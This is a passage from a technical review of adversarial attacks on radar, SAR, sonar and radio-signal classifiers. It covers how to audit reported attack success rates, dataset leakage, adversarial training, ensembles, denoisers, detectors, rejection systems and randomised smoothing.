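| Clean model | Every test uses the same site, day and receiver |

### Controls for the attack

A control replaces the adversarial perturbation with an equally strong one that was not designed to fool the classifier, usually noise of the same power and bandwidth. Two perturbations within the same max-norm limit can have different power.

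Another control is to shuffle the perturbation's samples, as Sandler and colleagues did in their radio trial. Shuffling changes the order of the values but keeps the values themselves, and therefore the power. It also spreads the energy over the whole recorded band, so a classifier that uses only part of the band receives less of that energy. A stricter version keeps the strength of each frequency and randomises only the phases.

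For reflectors, the control is a random layout of the same reflectors near the target, all facing the radar.

An unusual attack needs its own control, which for a warping attack is a random warp of the same size. Zhang and colleagues compared their warping attack, SRAW, with eight other attacks but did not include this control. Warping resamples the image, which smooths the speckle, so a network that relies on speckle might fail even when the warp is random. Without the control, readers can't tell how much of SRAW's success comes from choosing the warp well.

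The tester should also run the whole procedure with the perturbation set to zero. If turning a spectrogram back into sound causes errors by itself, those errors shouldn't count toward the attack's success rate.

A low success rate can mislead too, because the tester may have run the attack badly. An attack with full knowledge of the classifier should approach 100% success as the limit on how much it can change the input grows. If the classifier has a defence, the attack must also account for it.

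### Backgrounds and near-duplicates in radar data

In MSTAR, the ground around a vehicle differs slightly between vehicle types but looks much the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore use the ground to identify the vehicle, as Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect on MSTAR and the newer ATRNet-STAR with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small. For each dataset, Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, images with the vehicle blanked out, and images with everything except the vehicle blanked out.

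| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% result came from MSTAR images with everything removed except a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge. In new scenes, the network did better when the background was completely hidden. Pretraining on about 180,000 SAR images did not solve the problem, since SARATR-X, which was pretrained this way, still scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed.

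Because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, these figures measure how much information the background carries about the label, not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, studied eight networks trained on whole MSTAR images. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow or the ground with faint noise, in every combination, and measured how each region changed the score for the correct label. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total effect, depending on the network. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's pixels lowered AConvNet's score for the correct label. The networks were not trained on images with replaced regions, which may distort these shares somewhat.

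An attack that alters the ground around a vehicle may succeed on MSTAR by removing a clue that would not exist at another site. An assessor can check this by applying the vehicle and ground parts of the perturbation separately.

MSTAR also contains many images of the same vehicle from almost the same direction. Shaya warns that a random split puts these near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The standard MSTAR test avoids this by training at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17° and testing at 15°, but Zhang and colleagues split the images at random, three to one. Lemeire and colleagues included the classifier's training images when they measured fooling rates. Networks tend to classify images they trained on with higher confidence, so this may have made the attack look weaker.

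ATRNet-STAR's main test also uses a random split. The dataset's published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

Viewing angle can be a different shortcut in range profiles. If a dataset shows one ship mostly from behind and another mostly from the side, the angle alone helps to identify them. Brient and colleagues suspect this in one of their two ship datasets. With sequences of profiles from that dataset, giving a transformer the angle raised its accuracy from 65% to 96%, although many of the ships were similar in size. On the other dataset, which covers the angles more evenly, accuracy rose only from 80% to 91%.

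### Simulated radio signals

Besides its faulty AM and FM signals, RML2016.10a has a range of noise levels that can make an average fooling rate misleading. Half of its signals are weaker than the noise, and where the noise is strongest, a network's few correct answers are mostly guesses. Almost any disturbance can change a guess, so a fooling rate averaged over all noise levels mixes successful attacks with chance changes. Reporting a separate rate for each noise level avoids this.

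DeepSig, the company that distributes the RML datasets, now offers them for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers collect real data for new work. Many researchers still use the datasets. For example, *HFEMCNet* (2026) tests a new modulation classifier on three RML datasets, with training signals chosen at random. Testing on a random split of simulated signals shows only that the network works under the conditions of that simulation.

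Better simulated datasets are available. *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (2024) uses RML22, an updated dataset with more carefully chosen signal settings. IEEE DataPort's *Synthetic Digitally Modulated Signal Datasets for Automatic Modulation Classification* offers two sets of 112,000 signals with the same eight modulations but different generation settings. An assessor can train a classifier on one set and test it on the other before attempting any attack.

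### Split recordings in ship-noise data

Researchers usually cut ship recordings into pieces a few seconds long. If they divide the pieces between training and test sets at random, the network is tested on ships, and often on recordings, that were also in its training data. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training the same type of network on splits with and without this overlap. The VTUAD, UniqueShip and DeepShip recordings all come from hydrophones near Vancouver.

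| Dataset | Random split | Ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip | 82.6% | 66.5% |

The split supplied with VTUAD gave 89.3%, so anyone who uses it unchanged gets the inflated figure. Hashemi and colleagues propose three rules: keep all recordings of each ship in the same set, keep all background noise from each day in the same set, and publish the split.

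Many earlier results are hard to check. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no previous study had disclosed how it split its data into training and test sets. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) reached 99.1% on a ready-made split of ShipsEar, but could not trace which recording each piece came from. They cite another study that kept all pieces of a recording in the same set and reached 64.0% with a different network. When they tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95.1%, their version scored 99.5% on its training data but only 62.1% on held-out recordings, although details missing from the original paper could explain part of the gap.

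Feng and colleagues' sonar tests may have the same fault. If so, their attacks may have disrupted the classifier's ability to recognize particular recordings rather than ship types.

Shuffling the labels can help show whether a classifier has learned to recognize recordings rather than ship types. Hummel and colleagues found that a pretrained audio network's features group sounds by recording far more than by ship type. They then randomly reassigned ship types to recordings and retrained their classifier. On DeepShip, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.9%, about what guessing among four classes would give, so the original classifier had learned something about ship types. On ShipsEar, it fell from 74.0% to 44.6%, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes. The ShipsEar test set had only 21 recordings, so luck or an uneven mix of classes could explain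 why accuracy stayed above 20%.

Keeping recordings apart also shows how small some test sets are. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* provides a ShipsEar split with one test recording each for dredgers, fishing boats and mussel boats. A fooling rate for dredgers on this split would describe one recording, however many pieces it was cut into.

### What the percentage counts

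Accuracy under attack includes inputs that the classifier got wrong anyway, and the fooling rate excludes them. Let C be the clean accuracy, A the accuracy under attack, and w the share of all inputs that were wrong when clean but became correct under attack. The fooling rate is

F = (C − A + w) / C

Papers that report only C and A leave w unknown, so a reader can calculate only the lowest possible fooling rate, (C − A)/C.

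White-box and transfer rates measure different things. A transfer rate gives little evidence of how well an outsider's attack would work if both networks were trained on the same images, as Peng and colleagues (2024) showed with their simulated data. An assessor also should not quote the rate for the best pair of surrogate and victim, because a real attacker cannot choose the pair after seeing the results.

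An average success rate of 50% could mean that the attack fools the classifier on every truck and no tank. Hameed and colleagues' radio perturbation, for example, hardly affected CPFSK signals. The average also depends on how the tester calculates it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of 90 tank images and 90% of 10 truck images. Its success rate is 18% over all images, but 50% if the tester computes a rate for each class and then averages those rates, as Lemeire and colleagues do. Both methods are legitimate, but their results aren't comparable.

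Success rates from different physical models cannot be ranked against each other. SAIPAS's 69.1% is lower than SMGAA's 87.2% and SAR-PATT's 97.9%, but only SAIPAS had to work from every direction, so the gap may come from the assumptions rather than the methods. A fair comparison would test each attack on the same network and images, with the same angles and amount of metal, and score the results with the most complete simulation available.

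### The classifier without an attack

A classifier may perform poorly in the field even when nobody attacks it. The network that Shaya trained on two ATRNet-STAR scenes scored 96.8% on new images of those scenes but 22.8% on images of other scenes. On those other scenes, even an attack with a fooling rate of 100% could lower accuracy by only 22.8 percentage points.

A change in viewing angle also causes errors. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's depression angle differed by 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Gaps in the training data made some errors worse. In one test, the training data included images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but showed the other ten only from an angle 45° away. The network identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time and labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types.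 An operator would see the name of a known vehicle, as in a successful attack.

An assessor should ask for clean accuracy on recordings from a different day, a different site and a different receiver, changing one at a time. If a paper reports none of these results, its fooling rate applies only to the conditions of the original recordings.

### A worked audit

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 recordings correctly, 700 when noise is added, and 400 under an attack of the same power as the noise. The paper might report a 60% error rate under attack, but 20 points of that are errors the classifier makes without either.

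If no recording changes from wrong to right, the attack fools the classifier on 400 of 800 recordings (50%), and noise fools it on 100 (12.5%). Noise does not explain the remaining 37.5 percentage points, which are three quarters of the attack's effect.

Without that assumption, the fooling rate could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. It would be 75% if all 200 of the original errors became correct under attack, because only 200 of the 800 originally correct answers would then still be correct. Finding the exact rate requires the results for each recording.

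Those results would also show whether the attack and the noise affect the same recordings. Under the first assumption, the attack makes the classifier mislabel 300 to 400 recordings that it labels correctly with noise alone. The exact number depends on how many recordings are affected by both.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 recordings correctly, and an attack succeeds on 50% of those 800. If the recordings are independent, the success rate is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. If they are pieces of recordings from 20 ships, and attacks on pieces from the same ship tend to succeed or fail together, the 800 amount to about 16 independent cases and the uncertainty rises to about 25 points either way.

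Finally, suppose the classifier scores only 55% in another harbour with no attack. The change of harbour alone lowers accuracy by 25 points, compared with 40 for the attack. The attack would have to be tested again in the new harbour, since its fooling rate in the first is not a reliable estimate of its rate there.

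## Hardening the classifier through training and design

An engineer whose classifier fails an attack test can retrain it, redesign it or combine it with other classifiers. A white-box test of the defence requires new perturbations designed against the finished classifier. Perturbations designed for the old version may fail only because the network has changed, and an informed attacker would design new ones.

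### Adversarial training

The most common method is *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, apply it to modulation recognition and write it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The inner problem is the attacker's: find the perturbation δᵢ within the limit ε that raises the loss L most for training input xᵢ with label yᵢ. The outer problem is the defender's: find the parameters θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over N inputs. In practice, training alternates between the two:

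1. Take a batch of labelled inputs.
2. Hold the network fixed and use FGSM or PGD to compute a perturbation for each input.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed inputs, using the true labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones no longer suit the changed network.

Each PGD step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training against ten-step PGD takes roughly 11 times as long as ordinary training, but the finished network runs just as fast.

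The larger drawback of adversarial training is usually a loss of accuracy on clean signals. Some faint features help to identify a signal, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Adversarial training discourages the network from using these features, so it makes less use of them even when nobody is attacking.

Maroto and colleagues looked for this change by computing perturbations that push signals towards the two-phase scheme BPSK. On an ordinary network, the perturbation moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. On the retrained network, it moved them towards the positions BPSK symbols occupy, which suggests that the network had learned more about the modulation itself. They show this for only two signals.

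### Training against the wrong kind of change

Adversarial training protects only against the changes that the inner problem allows. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* shows how much this matters for radar images. The researchers trained one copy of AConvNet against PGD with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and another against their own attack, SMGAA, which adds simulated scatterers. To save time during training, they started SMGAA from one set of three scatterers instead of 100 sets, and ran it for 20 steps instead of up to 90.

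| Test | Ordinary training | Trained against scatterers | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

The researchers appear to have attacked each retrained network with full knowledge of it, although they do not state this. Training against PGD gave almost no protection from scatterers. Training against scatterers helped considerably against them but made the network much weaker against PGD.

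The first failure occurred because PGD training didn't include changes as large as those a reflector can cause. A reflector half as bright as the brightest part of a vehicle can change a pixel by about 30 times the PGD limit.

A linear classifier suggests why the second might happen. Suppose two classifiers are equally confident about a clean image, but one uses 100 pixels with weights of size 0.1 and the other uses 2,500 pixels with weights of size 0.02. If PGD can change every pixel by up to 8/255, it can move the first classifier's score by 0.31 and the second's by 1.57. If a reflector instead brightens nine pixels that both classifiers use by 0.5 each, the scores move by 0.45 and 0.09. Spreading the evidence over more pixels therefore makes a classifier less vulnerable to a reflector but more vulnerable to PGD.

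If both kinds of change are possible, an engineer therefore has to train and test against both. The table does not show how the network would perform against real reflectors, or against an arrangement designed to work from every direction.

Radio is a more favourable case because whatever an attacker transmits arrives as a change to the IQ samples. Training against every change up to a given power therefore also covers every transmitted perturbation up to that received power. However, this training lowers accuracy on clean signals in order to resist many perturbations that no transmitter could deliver. The reasoning also requires a limit on total power. Maroto and colleagues instead limited the change to each sample, which leaves out short, strong bursts of the same total power.

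### How strong the training attack should be

Maroto and colleagues trained two networks on RML2018.01a, a simulated dataset with 24 modulations, using seven-step PGD. They then attacked the networks using 20-step PGD with full knowledge of each one. The networks' accuracies are low partly because the dataset includes signals far weaker than the noise.

| Network | Training | No attack | PSR -25 dB | PSR -20 dB | PSR -15 dB |
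|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Simple convolutional | PGD at -20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Simple convolutional | PGD at -15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | PGD at -20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | PGD at -15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

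Training with stronger perturbations made the simple network more robust but did not help the ResNet, even against attacks at -15 dB. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and recommend tuning the perturbation strength for each network.

They also repeated the test with noise added after the perturbation, 20 dB below the signal, as a simple model of the path from attacker to receiver. Under attack at -20 dB, the noise raised the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the ResNet trained at -20 dB gained only 0.3 points. A test without noise therefore exaggerates the benefit of the training.

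Whether the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. The ResNet trained at -20 dB loses 24.7 points of accuracy on clean signals and gains 14.8 points under attack at the same strength. If all errors matter equally, it makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 63% of signals are under attack. The threshold is about 29% for the simple network, and only about 2% for the SAR network trained against scatterers if the attacker uses three scatterers. An engineer might still accept more errors overall to prevent a particular error, such as labelling a fire-control radar as a civilian one.

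One training strength may not suit every class. In an earlier test on RML2016.10a, the network trained with perturbations at -20 dB could no longer distinguish 16QAM from 64QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbations were strong enough to turn one modulation into the other. The geometry supports this, since moving every 16QAM symbol halfway to the nearest 64QAM position takes a perturbation about 20 dB below the signal. With a stronger perturbation, the original label is arguably wrong, and training the network to keep it does harm. Maroto and colleagues suggest setting the perturbation limit separately for each modulation.

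### How long the input should be

With longer recordings, Flowers and colleagues' networks did better on clean signals but worse under a strong attack. Part of the reason can be seen in a linear classifier, where doubling the recording's length doubles the signal's contribution to the score but increases the contribution of random noise only by a factor of about 1.4. If the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) stays the same, the perturbation's contribution also doubles. The extra samples therefore strengthen the signal relative to the noise, but not relative to the perturbation.

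An engineer should choose the length by testing each option on both clean and adversarial inputs. The networks in that comparison were trained in the ordinary way, so the best length might change after adversarial training.

### Fitting a robust network on small hardware

Satellites and battery-powered sensors often need small networks, and making a network smaller can undo its robustness. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, address this for SAR. They first train a network against ten-step PGD at 8/255. They then remove its channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature map) one at a time, choosing next the channel with the highest value of

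P = g / (S + ε)

g is the saving in computing time or another hardware resource, S estimates how much the network relies on the channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each removal they attack the network again, and they stop when its accuracy under attack has fallen by 5% of its original value. Finally, they briefly retrain the smaller network against PGD and round most of its weights to eight-bit integers. The table gives their results on MSTAR.

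| Network | Clean accuracy, full → compressed | Accuracy under PGD, full → compressed | Size, full → compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% → 97.5% | 75.7% → 73.8% | 1.96 → 0.54 MB |
| AlexNet | 92.3% → 92.4% | 75.4% → 73.1% | 228 → 12.5 MB |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% → 94.1% | 83.8% → 82.5% | 1.01 → 0.18 MB |

On a programmable chip, the compressed AlexNet classified an image in 0.22 milliseconds using about 6 millijoules. A version for a smaller chip, comparable to chips built for space, took 0.49 milliseconds and was 71.6% accurate under attack.

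Compression lowered performance only slightly, but these results do not show how much adversarial training reduced accuracy, because there is no ordinarily trained network for comparison. An ordinarily trained AlexNet in the SMGAA study scored 96.3% on the same MSTAR test set, which suggests a reduction of about four points, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

The attack was white-box for the full networks, but this is less certain for the compressed ones. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not explain how PGD got around this. An assessor could check by designing perturbations on the unrounded version and applying them to the rounded one. The study tested only pixel changes, so a compressed network still needs a separate test with reflectors.

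Small networks may also gain less from adversarial training. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* compares two transformers trained the same way against PGD. With a perturbation 20 dB below the signal, the large one kept 63.1% accuracy and the small one 50.8%.

The researchers narrowed this gap with *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Here the student imitates the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the signal influences every other part. The training loss adds the student's classification error on attacked signals to the difference between the two networks' attention maps on those signals. The teacher has four layers and 801,675 parameters, while the student has two layers and 230,699.

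Under a white-box PGD attack of the same strength aimed at the finished student, the student was about 63% accurate, roughly equal to the teacher and 26 points above a small transformer with ordinary training. In a separate test with simulated fading, the student beat plain adversarial training by 19 points in one type of channel and 10 in another.

Distillation also made the student's loss gradient much smaller. This can be a warning sign, because a network with tiny gradients may resist PGD but not other attacks. In that case, perturbations from another network might work better than the white-box attack. Here they worked worse, leaving the student with 80% accuracy, so there is no sign of this problem.

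*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) defends a range-profile classifier by combining a faster form of adversarial training with two steps at run time, one that cleans the input and one that looks for anomalies. The paper tests this defense on a small convolutional network, using 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target. The combination cut the attack success rate to 9.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and added less than 20% to processing time.

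Shen and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker knew all three parts of the defence. If PGD targeted only the network, the 9.2% could rise sharply against an attacker who also accounts for the cleaning and anomaly detection. Because this is a single figure for the whole defence, it also does not show how much the training contributed compared with the other two steps.

### Combining different networks

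A perturbation designed for one network may fail on another that is different enough. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by training the same network designs on IQ samples and on the signal's frequency content. At a PSR of -13 dB, an FGSM attack on a convolutional network trained on IQ samples cut that network's accuracy to 39.1%. The version trained on frequency content still classified 89.5% of the attacked signals correctly.

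Sahay and colleagues' defence averages the outputs of eight networks, four for each kind of input, with two different architectures. All eight also train on copies of the signals with random noise added. The researchers attacked the ensemble with perturbations from a different surrogate network, at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of -10 dB. The surrogate scored 22.2% on the attacked signals, while the ensemble scored 90.5%. An ensemble of networks with the same design and input scored only 25.9%, so adding networks helped little unless they differed.

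All tests of the complete ensemble were black-box. An attacker who knew its members could design one perturbation against all of them, because the conversion from IQ samples to frequencies is a fixed, differentiable calculation. Even an attacker without that knowledge could use several surrogates that together accept both kinds of input. The tests used only four modulations from each of two datasets, and most used a high SNR of 18 dB. When Sahay and colleagues varied the SNR on one dataset, the ensemble's accuracy under attack held up above 2 dB but fell at lower values.

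Diversity is therefore most useful when the defender can keep the design secret. In this case it also requires about eight times as much computation, which conflicts with the need for small networks.

### Training for attacks and new conditions together

A network trained to resist attacks may still fail in a different radio environment. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, from November 2025, describes a method for handling both attacks and changes of environment. Before deployment, the network trains on many combinations of attack and surrogate model. For each combination, a copy of the network takes a few training steps on one part of the attacked data and is then tested on the rest. Training then adjusts the original network's parameters so that future copies will do better after those few steps. The aim is a network that can adapt quickly to an attack it was not trained on.

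After deployment, the classifier adapts to its new environment using unlabelled signals and a few labelled ones. A second network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal comes from the old or the new environment. The classifier learns to label signals correctly while making the second network fail, which pushes it towards features that both environments share.

The researchers trained on RML2016.10a and tested on attacked signals from RML2018.01a, using seven modulations that occur in both. The table gives error rates, and random guessing would be wrong about 86% of the time.

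| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Adaptation with 5 labelled signals per class | Adaptation with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals only | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Training for quick adaptation | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

Both parts of the method help, but the best version still misclassifies almost two in five signals. The study gives no error rates for clean signals in the new environment, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack causes.

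All the attacks came from surrogates, so none was white-box against the final network. The researchers paired five attack methods with 11 surrogate designs and held back five of the 55 pairs for testing. Each method occurs in 11 pairs, so every method used in testing must also have appeared in training.

The adaptation step needs labelled signals from the new environment. These come from pilot signals, which are known transmissions from a cooperating sender. A spectrum manager or a communications receiver may have them, but an eavesdropper would have to label an opponent's signals some other way. Even without adaptation, the method reduced errors by 12 points compared with ordinary adversarial training.

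## Detecting, cleaning or rejecting suspicious signals

An operator can also protect a classifier as each signal arrives. Software can remove a perturbation before classification, look for statistical signs of one, or withhold a label. A fourth method, randomised smoothing, gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. The operator can also use the sensor, for example to view the target from a second direction.

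Cleaning, detection and rejection often stop perturbations designed to fool the classifier alone, so each result should be judged mainly by whether the test included an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat both the classifier and the defence.

### Why defences fail against informed attackers

Many published defences in computer vision fell to adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and got around seven of them. The problem it identified is that a defence can spoil the gradient an attacker relies on without removing the adversarial examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens:

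- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- The defence makes random choices, so the gradient changes from run to run. The attacker can average it over many runs.
- The defence runs networks many times in a row, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can look for a shorter calculation with nearly the same output.

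According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a test against an attacker who ignores the defence is only a sanity check. An adaptive attack should almost always do much better, and if it doesn't, the tester probably designed it badly. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that it is also a warning sign when perturbations transferred from a different model succeed where the white-box attack fails.

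### Removing the perturbation

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* cleans radio signals with a network that has never seen an attack. In training, the researchers mix a clean signal x with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 1 the signal is clean, and at t = 0 only noise remains. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict x. In operation it receives the incoming signal and a fixed t, which sets how much noise it should assume. A low t removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal, as these accuracies for 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB show:

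| Assumed t | No attack | PGD, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43.6% | 42.9% | 39.8% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% |

The researchers chose 0.85. Under PGD attacks, they report accuracy at least 20.58% higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training. At a limit of 0.1, this means 42.3% accuracy, compared with at most about 35% for adversarial training. Training the denoiser took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, while adversarial training took 14.7 hours.

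The paper does not describe an attack on the denoiser and classifier together, and its results suggest that the attacks targeted only the classifier. AutoAttack combines four methods and is normally stronger than PGD, yet at the same perturbation limit it left accuracy higher, at 46.7%. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner left accuracy above 60%, but they search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the denoiser had little to undo. Because the published procedure runs the denoiser only once per signal, an informed attacker could easily compute a gradient through it.

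In work on images, *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier adaptive tests of one well-known denoiser were too weak. Its own test used the gradient of the whole process, averaged over many random runs, and took many attack steps. According to *PurSAMERE* (2026), cleaning methods hide gradients more when they rely heavily on randomness. Keeping the cleaning method secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that filters, compression and diffusion denoisers leave similar parts of an image open to perturbation, so an attacker might design a perturbation against one and use it against another.

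*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* describes a defense that compresses signals to remove detail. A network turns 1,024 IQ samples into 64 pieces and replaces each piece with one of 128 stored patterns, usually a close match. The result is 146 times smaller. A small perturbation has no effect if every piece still gets the same pattern. One design rebuilds a waveform from the patterns for an ordinary classifier, while another classifies the patterns directly.

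Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the direct design's accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 90%, while the undefended classifier's fell from 100% to about 33%. The rebuilding design stayed above 95% under small and medium perturbations. A similar autoencoder without stored patterns fell to 54% at 0.1, so much of the benefit comes from the patterns.

These tests used stored, high-SNR signals of six types. The direct design has two of the three features that can mislead a tester, because it chooses its patterns at random and choosing from a fixed list has no ordinary gradient. The paper gives the standard formulas for FGSM and PGD, which do not average over random choices. It describes testing the rebuilding design by attacking the signal first and cleaning it afterwards. A stronger attack could therefore lower both results.

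### Detecting an attack statistically

A detector flags suspicious signals without changing them. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) presented an early detector for radio that uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power. Each modulation has a typical range of ratios, and a signal's ratio stays the same if the signal simply weakens along its path. They compared the ratios of clean and attacked signals with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution.

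With 200 signals in each group, the test separated clean signals from FGSM-attacked ones for three phase modulations, but the evidence for 16QAM was weaker (p = 0.014). With 50, it missed the attack on 16QAM (p = 0.24). It also gave p = 0.0044 for two groups of clean BPSK signals, which would be a false alarm at a 1% threshold.

A test on groups of signals also fails if the attacker alters only a few of them. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the test's confidence fell as the share of adversarial inputs in a group shrank. Hardening the classifier may also interfere with detection. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) found that a similar test on the classifier's outputs became less reliable after the classifier was pretrained to resist attacks.

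For SAR, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, test one image at a time. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The software classifies the image several times with different weights drawn from those ranges and computes

uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and one bit when it is split evenly between two classes. If half the draws predict "tank" with certainty and half predict "truck" with certainty, the uncertainty is one bit. If every draw gives each class 50%, the uncertainty is zero, because all the draws make the same ambiguous prediction. Ye and colleagues expect predictions to differ between draws when an image is unlike the training data.

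The detector was tested on MSTAR images with one to three scatterers added by OTSA. It caught 66% to 86% of attacked images with false alarms on 10% of clean ones, and 81% to 92% with false alarms on 20%. OTSA is designed to cause a wrong label, not to keep the uncertainty low, so an attack that did both might escape detection more often.

Even at the best of these rates, false alarms could overwhelm an operator. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, a detector with an 86% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 86 attacked images and 990 clean ones, so only 8% of its alarms are real.

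### Refusing to answer

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, replace the end of a modulation network with a support vector machine. This older type of classifier scores each class by comparing the network's internal features ζ with stored training examples ζᵢ:

S(ζ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖ζ − ζᵢ‖²) + b

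The values αᵢ, yᵢ and b come from training, and γ sets how quickly a stored example's influence falls with distance. A signal unlike any stored example gets low scores, and the system rejects it without giving it a label if the highest score is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would have labelled correctly.

They then designed universal perturbations against the whole system, which had to produce a wrong label with a score above the threshold. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (a PSR of −10 dB), accuracy was almost 20% higher than for an undefended network. However, for each signal, the attack used a single gradient and searched along it for the smallest successful step. An iterative attack might be more effective.

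The hybrid training-time and run-time system by Zhang and colleagues adds adversarial training adapted to each signal. Training raises a signal's perturbation limit only until the attack on that signal succeeds, and gives signals with larger limits less definite labels. Under a white-box PGD attack on the complete system at a PSR of −20 dB, the system did about 12% better than an earlier rejection system and 30% better than ordinary adversarial retraining. If a signal's features lie far from every stored example, the formula's gradient almost vanishes, so a retest should start the attack from several points.

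The same study shows how much an adaptive attack can change a result. An earlier defence used an autoencoder to detect attacks, but it was tested on perturbations that were not designed to evade the autoencoder. The researchers designed new perturbations, adjusting them towards a wrong label whenever the classifier's label was still correct, and towards passing the autoencoder's check whenever the classifier was wrong. These perturbations reduced the defence's accuracy to 10%.

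The hybrid study counts a rejected attack as a correct result, which suits a system that can ask for another recording. But if a sender only wants to keep its modulation secret, every rejection is a success for the sender. A system that rejected 60% of attacked signals and labelled another 10% correctly would score 70% by this measure. Test reports should list correct labels, wrong labels and rejections separately.

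### What a certificate covers

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If nearly all the copies agree, a small perturbation cannot change the majority. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to some copies and note the most common label.
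2. Add fresh noise to many more copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute p, a lower limit for its true share at a chosen confidence.
4. If p is no more than one half, refuse to answer. Otherwise, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

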